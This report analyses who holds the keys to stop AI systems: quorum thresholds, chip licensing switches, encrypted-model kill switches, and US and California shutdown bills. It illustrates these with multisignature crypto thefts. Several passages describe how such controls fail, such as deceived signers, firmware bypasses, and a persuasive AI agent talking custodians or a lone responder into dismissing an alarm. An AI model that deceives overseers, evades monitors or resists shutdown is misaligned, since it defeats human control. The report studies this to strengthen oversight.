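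Drift lost roughly $24 million a minute. If collecting signatures for a stop order had taken 15 minutes, the order would have saved nothing. Drift therefore needed both a delay on rule changes and a very fast way to stop withdrawals.

Four Pillars compares Drift with Resolv, another cryptocurrency project, which attackers had robbed ten days earlier. Resolv had no multisignature. Drift's council was an improvement, but only a small one if a single misleading request was enough to deceive both signers.

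#### Orders that change who gives the orders

At Radiant, Bybit and Drift, the attackers used the captured signatures to take over the program that determined who could make payments, rather than to pay themselves directly. After that, they no longer needed the holders. A similar attack on the data centre would trick three holders into approving a new list of public keys for the power controller. The attackers could then shut the building down, restart it and lock the rightful holders out.

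An order to change who controls the shutdown system can usually wait, so an operator could require approval from at least four of the five holders, add a delay of several days, and have the controller announce the order to every holder through a separate channel. Bybit's three holders had no such protection because the same signatures could authorise either a routine transfer or a change of control.

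### How far the comparison with theft goes

Investigators have linked all four thefts to North Korea. The FBI attributed the Ronin and Bybit thefts to the country, the security firm Mandiant identified the group that robbed Radiant, and Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the Drift theft to North Korean actors. United Nations investigators cited by The Record estimated that North Korea made $3 billion from attacks on cryptocurrency platforms between 2017 and 2023. The four incidents therefore largely show what one government's hackers can do, and those hackers learn from each theft.

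Their reward was also enormous. A chance at $1.5 billion justifies months of preparation, while someone who captures the shutdown keys to a data centre gets no money unless they demand a ransom. Shutdown keys may therefore attract fewer attackers. But a hostile government might want the shutdown for its own sake, and the cases leave little doubt that such a government could deceive several trained holders. The cases are much better evidence of how keys are captured than of how often someone will try to capture them.

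Shutdown systems can also have defences that a public blockchain lacks. Rivas and colleagues point out that anyone who had collected the signatures for Bybit's wallet could submit them, and the attackers did so themselves. A power controller could accept orders only from a guarded control room or a private network. This would add an obstacle for attackers, but the room or network might be out of order when the key holders need it.

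#### Thefts that didn't happen

A successful theft usually becomes news, but an attempt that fails for lack of one signature usually doesn't, and even the victim may not know about it. If 1,050 firms using multisignatures each faced one serious attack a year, 1,000 of them might have well-separated keys and a 0.1% chance of losing their money, while the other 50 were careless and had a 5% chance. There would be an average of 3.5 thefts a year, mostly from the careless firms. People following the news would hear about those thefts but not about the more than 1,000 attacks that failed.

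The same gap makes it hard to compare thresholds. Three of the four thefts involved thresholds of two or three, but if most firms use those thresholds, most thefts would involve them even if higher thresholds were no safer. To compare them, researchers would need to know how many firms use each threshold and how often attackers try to defeat it. Nobody counts the attempts, and many firms have good reasons not to publish their thresholds.

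Reports of lost keys will also tend to come from systems that could not operate without the missing key. A loss does visible damage only if it leaves fewer keyholders than the threshold requires. A firm that loses one of five keys and still meets the threshold can replace it the next day without telling anyone.

### A lost key with no attacker

Thieves have no interest in stopping the rightful keyholders from acting, so these thefts offer little evidence about failed shutdowns. An election that nobody attacked offers better evidence. In autumn 2025, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for people who study codes and secure communication, voted online for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025).

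The voting system encrypted every ballot. The three members of the election committee each held a separate key, and all three were needed to decrypt the result. Voting lasted almost five weeks and closed on 14 November. DIGIT reports that two members then supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his key. Gutmann (2025) reposted the official announcement in *When your security is too secure*. The announcement called the loss an honest mistake and said it was now technically impossible to learn who had won.

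The IACR's members study key-sharing schemes professionally, but one of them still lost a decryption key. The IACR annulled the election and decided to hold it again with a 2-of-3 rule (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails about 3% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.03%.

heise online's *WTF* explains that the association chose the original rule so that no two trustees could work together to count the result or read individual votes. It was reasonable to worry more about collusion than about lost keys, because an association can repeat an election but cannot make a member's vote secret again after someone has read it. For a dangerous AI system, lost keys are likely to be the greater worry.

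The new rule lets any two trustees read the votes, which the old rule prevented. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog suggested requiring 3 of 5 instead. Two trustees would then be unable to read the votes on their own, and the election could tolerate two lost keys. With the same 1% chance of losing each key, this rule would fail only 0.001% of the time. But it would require two more trustees, and the committee had only three members.

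Shutdown operators can recover from a lost key in a way the IACR could not. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues distinguish between recovering a lost secret and recovering control by other means. The IACR needed the secret itself, because members had already cast votes that only the original keys could decrypt. Shutdown operators can regain control by adding a new public key to the power controller's list. The loss becomes permanent only if too few holders remain to approve that change. Under a 3-of-3 rule for changing the list, losing one key would be enough to block it.

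## Who would hold the keys in proposed AI chip off-switches

The data centre's operator can send an engineer to cut the power if the keys fail. A government worried about AI training in another country can't do that, so several researchers have proposed putting the switch inside the AI chips.

Nobody has tested these engineering proposals in use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to working. Off-switches built into chips still need research and development. Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start is in the lowest category, "speculative", because no prototype exists. Ansari expects hardware of this kind to take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough to matter.

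### Ten thousand locks with the same key

Petrie's 2025 design, the source of the nonces and expiring permits described earlier, would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and its operation does not work.
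2. Each block generates its own nonce, and the chip's owner sends the nonces to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a permit, which Petrie calls a licence, for each nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

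An attacker with a stolen chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks the blocks may need to be larger to defend against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

The large number of blocks protects against physical tampering, but not against theft of the authoriser's private key, which unlocks every block on every chip that accepts it.

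There would also be too many licences for the key holders to sign themselves. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day, when calculating the odds of a repeated nonce. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers would have to sign them, and the key holders would decide which chips the computers could license.

Automatic signing could undo the main advantage of a dead man's switch. If a holder's computer keeps signing until she tells it to stop, her absence counts as approval, and the computer will go on licensing chips even if she has been kidnapped. To prevent this, the computer's permission to sign should expire unless she renews it, perhaps once a week.

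### Backups and batches

To guard against the destruction of every authorising key, Petrie's design includes encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security, and hardware security modules, which are specialised devices that store and use keys. If every key were destroyed, the authoriser could not recover by issuing a new one, because the old public key is part of the chip's circuitry. The data centre's power controller does allow replacement keys, since the operator can change its list of keys. But a fixed list also stops attackers from adding their own keys.

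Each backup gives a thief another target. If each copy of a single key has a 2% chance of theft per year, keeping three backups raises the chance of losing control of the chips from 2% to almost 8%. The risk is smaller under a 3-of-5 rule, but giving every holder one equally exposed backup still raises the chance that a thief gets three different keys from 0.008% to about 0.06%. Encryption makes a stolen backup useless only if the thief can't also get the decryption key, which somebody has to keep too.

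To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring a quorum of independent parties, for example through a multisignature, and using separate keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the damage from one theft but make it more likely that some chips are lost. Suppose a million chips are split into ten equal batches, each with a single key that has a 2% annual chance of being stolen. The chance of losing at least one batch is then 18% a year, whereas one shared key would carry a 2% chance of losing all the chips. The average number of chips lost is the same.

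Whether this is an improvement depends on what an attacker could do with 100,000 chips. Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more, so even one stolen batch would be a failure by that standard. Batches of under 10,000 would need more than a hundred keys, and if those keys were stored in the same vault, one break-in could take them all.

Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, mentioning only national regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) argues that the choice matters because whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority. It lists three possible custodians: a group of stakeholder representatives, a minimum number of whom must agree; a regulator; or an escrow agent (a third party that keeps the key for others). The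 regulator and the escrow agent would each be a 1-of-1 system from the outside, so their security would depend on how they divided the key among their own staff.

### The manufacturer's key

A switch could reach existing chips much sooner as an update to their firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that this might take about a year. Each licence would allow one named chip a set number of clock cycles, the basic steps of its work. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

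The paper suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence in case one regulator's private key leaks. With nine regulators, a two-thirds requirement would be a 6-of-9 rule. The paper leaves the choice of regulators open but argues against giving the decision to chip manufacturers, who might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver licences that the regulators had signed.

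Manufacturers would still have power over the chips even if they had no role in licensing. A chip accepts new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it, so someone with the manufacturer's private key could install a version that ignores licences. An attacker could also get an employee to add a hidden way around the licence check. Even if nine regulators shared the licensing keys securely, compromising one company would be enough to bypass them. Petrie recognises that the manufacturer's key must be kept secure, but the proposed quorum covers only the regulators. The obvious fix is to require the regulators to sign firmware updates too.

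The firmware design may also be slow to stop a chip. To prevent owners from reusing licences, the chip has to record each used licence in memory that nobody can rewrite, which might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit and 100 licences had to last five years, each would need to cover about 18 days. Owners could delay a shutdown further by saving up unused licences, although regulators could demand proof that a chip had used its old ones before issuing more. The paper offers nonces as an alternative, and the 2025 design relies mainly on them.

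### Signing before a training run starts

Several parties could approve each large training run, rather than license chips for general use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes chips that would start a job only after every party had signed it. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes that chips for a training run start only when all parties have approved it.

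Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent, and describe them as requiring several authorised people. In the American system, though, the president alone orders a launch and several people carry it out. The locks are therefore a good precedent for controlling a weapon from a distance, but a weak one for having a group decide whether to use it.

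A rule requiring unanimous approval suits the start of a training run because, as with a rocket launch, a delay is rarely dangerous. However, approval at the start doesn't help if the model becomes dangerous a month later. The chips would need to stop partway through the run unless the parties signed again.

The signatories also have to know what they are signing. Sastry and colleagues point out that to judge a training run properly, signatories need details that the developer may want to keep from competitors and foreign governments. A signatory who sees only a short summary is much like Bybit's key holders, who approved a request they could not properly read. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it, but Sastry and colleagues say this needs more research.

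They are also unsure whether multiparty control would spread power or concentrate it. It would stop one reckless developer from acting alone, but give every party with a veto great power over the technology. Ansari adds practical questions that nobody has settled, including who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys, and what should happen when one doesn't respond.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

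The most detailed work on thresholds concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and can block the chip's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a licence could need a signature from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them or all of them.

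Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give sample code for the check. It counts valid signatures from authorised signers until it has enough, ignoring repeat signatures from the same signer. They would also vary the threshold with the decision. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing one setting within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. An update could also change who the signers are or how many must agree. The cryptocurrency thieves went after that kind of change, so it should have the highest threshold.

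*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how governments might share this power. All the states with signing power, called "approvers", would have to sign new rules for the chips, and each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months. If the approvers did not agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the existing ones.

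The threshold for extensions is lower to prevent one state from holding the others hostage. If an extension also needed every signature, one state could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips would be especially tempted to refuse.

If any single approver could extend the rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder but gives less protection in a small group. With three approvers, any two could refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in to their demands.

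This arrangement also makes it easier to stop everything than to restrict one dangerous activity. With five approvers, three could stop every chip by letting the rules expire, but banning one risky kind of training would take all five signatures. Aarne and Petrie note that the approver most willing to take risks would in effect set the limit. In an emergency, the other four might have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down every chip.

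With a fallback mode, chips whose permission had expired could still run in small groups or do specific jobs that authorities had approved in advance. Approvers might then be more willing to withhold a signature, because hospitals could keep using approved models. But Petrie and Aarne warn that if the fallback had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the cooperation of the chips' users.

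They also note that secret approvals would be hard to rule out. A state can prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that contains its private key. Each backup adds another device to account for, which makes the state harder to trust and its key easier to steal.

### Nine states, five signatures or seven

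Suppose nine states hold one key each, and every AI chip they cover needs a new licence each week. This is a dead man's switch, so the chips stop if the licences aren't renewed. Requiring seven signatures per licence instead of five would therefore make the chips easier to stop, because three states could block renewal by refusing to sign, rather than five.

| | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to stop a chip | 5 | 3 |
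| Lost or destroyed keys that stop every chip | 5 | 3 |
| Keys a thief needs to license chips himself | 5 | 7 |
| Six states approve and three refuse | Chips run | Chips stop |
| Chance of a stop if each state has a 30% chance of refusing | 10% | 54% |
| Chance of at least one accidental stop per year if each state can sign 90% of the time | 4.5% | 94% |
| The same if each state can sign 99% of the time | Under 0.0001% | 0.4% |

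The percentages assume that the states act independently. If they do, requiring seven signatures is better when the main fear is that the chips will keep running when they should stop. If a worrying test result gave each state a 30% chance of refusing to sign, the chips would stop about half the time with a threshold of seven and one time in ten with a threshold of five.

Allies would often vote together. Suppose there are two blocs of four states and one neutral state. If a license for chips needs five votes, either bloc can grant it by winning over the neutral state, but if it needs seven, each bloc has a veto.

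Licences apply to particular chips, so the states could also use refusals against each other. With a threshold of seven, any three states could block one rival's chips while approving everyone else's. The rival could do the same to them if it had two allies. With a threshold of five, it would take five states to cut off a rival, but those five could also license their own chips without anyone else's consent.

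Raising the threshold from five signatures to seven makes it harder for a member state to run forbidden training but easier for it to shut down everybody's chips. The state already has one key, so to run forbidden training it would need to steal four more with a threshold of five, or six more with a threshold of seven. To shut down everybody's chips, it could withhold its own signature and would then need to disable four other keys with a threshold of five, but only two with a threshold of seven.

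A deadlock over renewals stops the chips under either rule, but it is more likely when seven signatures are required. Aarne and Petrie say that a major state would want enough votes to block new rules alone, and they give that number as n − k, which is two in the 7-of-9 case. Blocking would take three votes, because two refusals still leave seven signatures. If each state has one vote, none has a veto under either threshold, and the most powerful states might refuse to join for that reason.

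Requiring seven of nine signatures might suit licences for the largest experimental training runs, where an accidental stop would mainly waste time and money. Requiring five would be safer for chips that run public services. Either way, each state would need a signing office with reliable staff and equipment. If each office were available only 90% of the time, a 7-of-9 rule would almost certainly cause an accidental shutdown within a year.

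### Splitting the key to the AI itself

The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes locking the AI system instead of the chip. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities.) The system would train and run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The key would be split into n shares, and any m of their custodians could together send the system readable questions or read its answers. A second technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, would hide the whole key even while a program was using it.

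The custodians would monitor the system's inputs and outputs. If it behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares to leave fewer than the number needed to communicate with it. If three of five shares were needed, they would have to destroy three. Unlike refusing a licence, destroying shares can't be undone, and it fails if someone has kept copies of them.

According to the post, more keys make the system more secure but harder to use. The threshold also matters, as it does for the data centre's keys. If four of five custodians were needed, the system would be unavailable whenever two were away. Every question and answer would have to pass through the quorum, so lack of time would be a bigger problem for custodians than lack of practice.

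The post also proposes keeping the custodians' identities secret. This would make them harder to bribe or threaten, but outsiders could not easily check that the custodians were still alive or that no single person had acquired three shares.

One commenter replied that custodians can detect bad behaviour only if they see the decrypted output, which makes people the weakest part of the scheme. The post's author agreed that the scheme can't solve this and called it a marginal improvement on a physical kill switch. The experiments on AI persuasion support the objection, because a system that could persuade three custodians to trust it would not need to break the encryption.

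Another commenter said that a physical switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job. Unlike the switch, the encryption would also prevent a thief who copied the system from using it without enough shares. That advantage is a long way off because, according to the post, the encryption would likely require too much computation for the system to compete with an ordinary one.

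### Can a quorum make a built-in switch safe?

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of these proposals would modify, rejects the idea. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and says it would create a single point of failure. The company notes that its processors are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

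Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that no government can turn off, but part of its objection is strong. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system. Sastry and colleagues likewise warn that hostile hackers, or an AI system with harmful goals, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure.

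A quorum prevents any one key from being a single point of failure. Under a 5-of-9 rule, one stolen key can neither stop a chip nor keep it running. But a quorum does not protect against a mistake in the circuit that checks the signatures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, and warns that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Petrie's design could include several kinds of security block so that one flaw would not defeat them all. This helps against an attacker who wants to run a chip without permission, but it could make accidental stops more likely, because a fault in any one kind might disable an essential operation.

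A quorum also doesn't give the chip's owner a choice. A hospital whose scanner has stopped would care little whether one government or five made the decision. Most of the proposals would avoid stopping such equipment by covering only specialised AI chips, and the fallback mode would protect some users of those chips.

Ansari's main objection is political. Whoever can disable chips remotely gains leverage over every country that depends on them, and Ansari argues that many states will find this unacceptable. This is a plausible judgement, though not one based on a survey of governments. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, often used as a model in proposals for AI treaties, can't switch off a country's nuclear plants remotely.

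Sharing the keys among several states would help those that receive one, but countries without a key would still depend on the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller countries could act together as a single approver, which would give them some influence, though only if they agreed with each other. Every country would also have to trust the chipmaker, because a hidden weakness could let the chipmaker's government bypass the vote.

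Aarne and Petrie also describe a rule that would remove much of the political objection, in which a licence from any one of the major states is enough. Each member could always license its own chips, so none could lose them against its will, but the others also could not stop a member determined to continue. A thief would need only one key. If nine states held keys and each key had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 17%.

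## Who can order an AI system stopped in 2026

The chip designs are still proposals, so anyone who wants an AI system stopped in 2026 has to get a company that runs it to act. Governments have few clear powers to force a company to do so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and Congress has created no general power to order a stop.

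The US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable on 12 June. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't tell how many officials had to agree to it. Anthropic complied, but objected that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known. It then trained a filter to block the weakness, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July.

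The Hugging Face break-in in July added to the pressure on lawmakers to write clearer rules.

### One Secretary and two advisers

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Lieu's published text, dated ten days earlier, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others AI systems that each took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a system from answering requests and shut it down.

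The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of this after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The Secretary would therefore decide alone, as the president does for an American nuclear launch. If all three officials had to agree, and each independently had a 90% chance of being available and willing, a justified order would fail 27% of the time instead of 10%.

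The definition of a covered incident includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes an AI interfering with a shutdown, hiding what it is doing from a monitor or pursuing goals its developer did not intend, so the Secretary would not have to wait for that much harm. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, but it is unclear whether an attack by an AI that had escaped from a test would count.

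The company would still have the controls. If it defied an order, it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in penalties. The Attorney General could also sue, which adds to the risk of defying an order.

The bill has no rule about who at the company should hold shutdown keys or how many keyholders must act together. A company could apparently comply while using a 5-of-5 rule, which failed 41% of the time in the earlier calculation. If a technical defect stopped the switch from working, the company would have 30 days after discovering the defect to fix it without being in violation. This grace period gives companies less reason to hide faults they find in tests, but it also protects a company that first discovers a fault when a real shutdown order fails.

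### Telling a real order from a forged one

Suppose a caller tells the data centre's duty manager that the Secretary has ordered a shutdown within 90 minutes. Under the bill, the order would not need a signature, a code or a call back to a known number. The company would have to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would then have to check. The Secretary might therefore discover a forged order only when the company reported that it had obeyed.

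The Department of Homeland Security could prevent this by giving each company a public key in advance, then putting an expiry time on every order and signing it. The department would then have to decide how many officials should share the signing key, which is the same problem the data centre's operator has.

The bill also does not name a deputy who could act if the Secretary were unreachable. General rules on acting officials would presumably provide one, but a company also needs to know whose order to accept. The department could settle both matters in the binding rules on shutdown capability that the bill requires, or in the voluntary standards due within 180 days.

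The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez argues that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

### Companies first, governments second

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. This avoids the problem of forged government orders, but nobody outside the company could order a stop, even if the company was ignoring a danger to protect its revenue. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked on 16 September for unanimous consent to fast-track the bill, and that Senator Rand Paul objected. That single objection blocked the fast track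 but did not defeat the bill.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could use this power before any incident and before the company had released a model. These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

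California has gone furthest in working out when a government should take over from a company. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state officials and outside experts to study the idea again. Their task included having an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

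Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It gives the developer first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. The state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The state's order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

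Giving the company the first chance makes sense because its engineers know the system best. But the state needs a deadline for deciding that a company has failed to act, and press accounts of the report don't mention one. They also refer only to "state officials", so it is unclear who would sign an order.

Newsom's AI safety recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

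| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Who could block or lift it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | The Secretary on reconsideration, or a federal appeals court |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company |
| Frontier Act | The Secretary of Commerce, for AI development | Not described in WLRN's summary |
| California's recommendations | The company first, then the state | A court, or the state once the danger has passed |

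#### A commission of seven

A proposed California ballot initiative would instead give the power to a group. It would create an AI safety commission with seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm.

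In the model of the unilateralist's curse, one unbiased official mistakenly orders a harmful stop 16% of the time and fails to order a justified one equally often. If seven commissioners judged independently and decided by majority, both error rates would fall to about 1.5%, but the commission would have to assemble at least four members before it could act.

### Several authorities, one company

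If Congress and California adopted all these powers, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and the state could each order the same company to make some kind of stop without the others' agreement. Their powers would differ. In the same model, going from one authority to three independent ones raises the chance of a harmful stop from 16% to 40% and lowers the chance that nobody orders a justified stop from 16% to 0.4%.

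The second figure depends on a company obeying whichever authority gives the order. If the company refuses, having three authorities helps much less. The authorities may also depend on the company to tell them that something is wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the company 15 days to report an incident. California's report recommends cutting the state's existing limit from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe may be imminent.

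A single order may not be enough either, because an AI agent can run on several companies' servers. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. California's report likewise recommends that developers plan shutdowns with their cloud providers. If three providers each had an independent 90% chance of stopping their copies in time, all three would succeed only about 73% of the time. Extra stopping points help if any one of them can stop the agent, but if copies are running independently, the operator needs all of them to work.

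### Objections to a mandatory switch

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill partly because it was so broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

Businesses that depend on a model could also lose it without warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The earlier version would have to be ready before the emergency, and it might share the fault that made the newer one dangerous.

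Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The system would stay off in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. A hospital that relied on the system could therefore wait a week for the outcome of the company's request. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide.

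Anthropic made a different objection in June. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". This is a reason to have a written statute and not to leave the decision to one official who doesn't have to show evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on each order, but sets no deadline.

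A law that requires every large developer to be able to shut its models down quickly could also give attackers a single target at each company, much as Nvidia warned about switches in chips. Under the bill, public-records laws would not apply to the private information that companies submit. That would help keep the details of their switches from attackers, but it would also make it harder for outside experts to find weaknesses.

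Even a perfectly secure switch might not stop every model. According to Al Bayan, California's report says that disabling models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

If a shutdown requires a quorum, the system keeps running while the keyholders are undecided. OpenAI has announced the opposite default for agents that its AI monitor flags as dangerous. Responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This resembles the half-hour Minuteman timer, except that the AI monitor's flag serves as the first vote.

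To compare the two approaches, suppose each person has a 90% chance of being available when an alert arrives. Suppose also that, after 30 minutes, an available person is right about whether the danger is real 60% of the time, wrong 5% of the time, and still unsure 35% of the time. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that people judge independently.

| Rule | Dangerous activity continues | Harmless activity stops |
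|---|---|---|
| One responder pauses unless sure that the alarm is false | 14.5% | 36% |
| The same, with an automatic pause if nobody responds | 4.5% | 46% |
| An automatic pause unless two responders are both sure that the alarm is false | 0.2% | 71% |
| One holder stops the activity only if sure that the danger is real | 46% | 4.5% |
| Any 1 of 5 holders, if sure that the danger is real | 2% | 21% |
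| Any 3 of 5 holders, if sure that the danger is real | 43% | 0.09% |

When one person decides, pausing by default cuts the chance that dangerous activity continues from 46% to 14.5%, but causes eight times as many unnecessary pauses. That is probably worthwhile for an experimental agent that engineers can restart in a few minutes, but it would be a terrible rule for shutting down a hospital's records.

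The 1-of-5 rule seems to do better than OpenAI's on both counts. But five people looking at the same confusing alert are likely to all be unsure. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the 1-of-5 rule would let dangerous activity continue 40% of the time. A default determines what happens when people remain unsure, which adding more people can't do if they all share the same doubts.

A default to pause also changes what an attacker has to do. An attacker must keep three holders from signing to prevent a stop under a 3-of-5 quorum. If the system pauses by default and one responder can dismiss an alarm as false, the attacker needs to deceive only that person, and a persuasive AI agent might try this itself. Requiring two people to dismiss an alarm makes the deception harder, although the table suggests that unnecessary pauses would then become very common.

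Thirty minutes may also be too long, since the thieves who robbed Drift needed only 12. OpenAI could restrict an agent's network access as soon as the alert arrives, then use the half-hour to decide whether to stop it altogether.

### Named people and tested stops

Anthropic's published rules require its models never to resist a shutdown, and Microsoft AI proposed a similar rule in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of both but point out that the rules leave open who holds the switch and who decides to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to giving outside evaluators access to their work. Rosenbacke and colleagues think, however, that at most AI laboratories an outsider can warn the company or publish concerns but cannot stop anything.

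One proposal is for every company to publish the name of a person with the authority to stop a system, along with the date the arrangement began. A committee or job title would not be enough under this proposal, because somebody should be able to explain the decision afterwards. The person doesn't have to hold all the keys. At the data centre, one named manager could decide on a stop while any two of the five holders carried it out.

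If only one manager can order a shutdown, the company may be unable to reach that person at night. If the manager is reachable 90% of the time, one order in ten fails before any key holder is told. Naming two deputies, each taking over only if everyone ahead of them is unreachable, would cut the failure rate to 0.1%, assuming that each is also reachable 90% of the time and that their absences are independent. As with Britain's nuclear deputies, the company would need a reliable way to confirm that the people ahead in line were unreachable.

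Perez describes an accident that shows why somebody should have a clear duty to act, even when everybody has the power to. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez also cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so this case may be unusual.

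Whoever has the authority to stop an AI system also needs the technical means to do it. Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents found that people mostly lacked the legal or institutional power to stop the system in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. Two AI models classified the incidents, so the proportions may reflect their errors. Still, the difference suggests that a law aimed at AI agents should require working controls as well as name who may use them.

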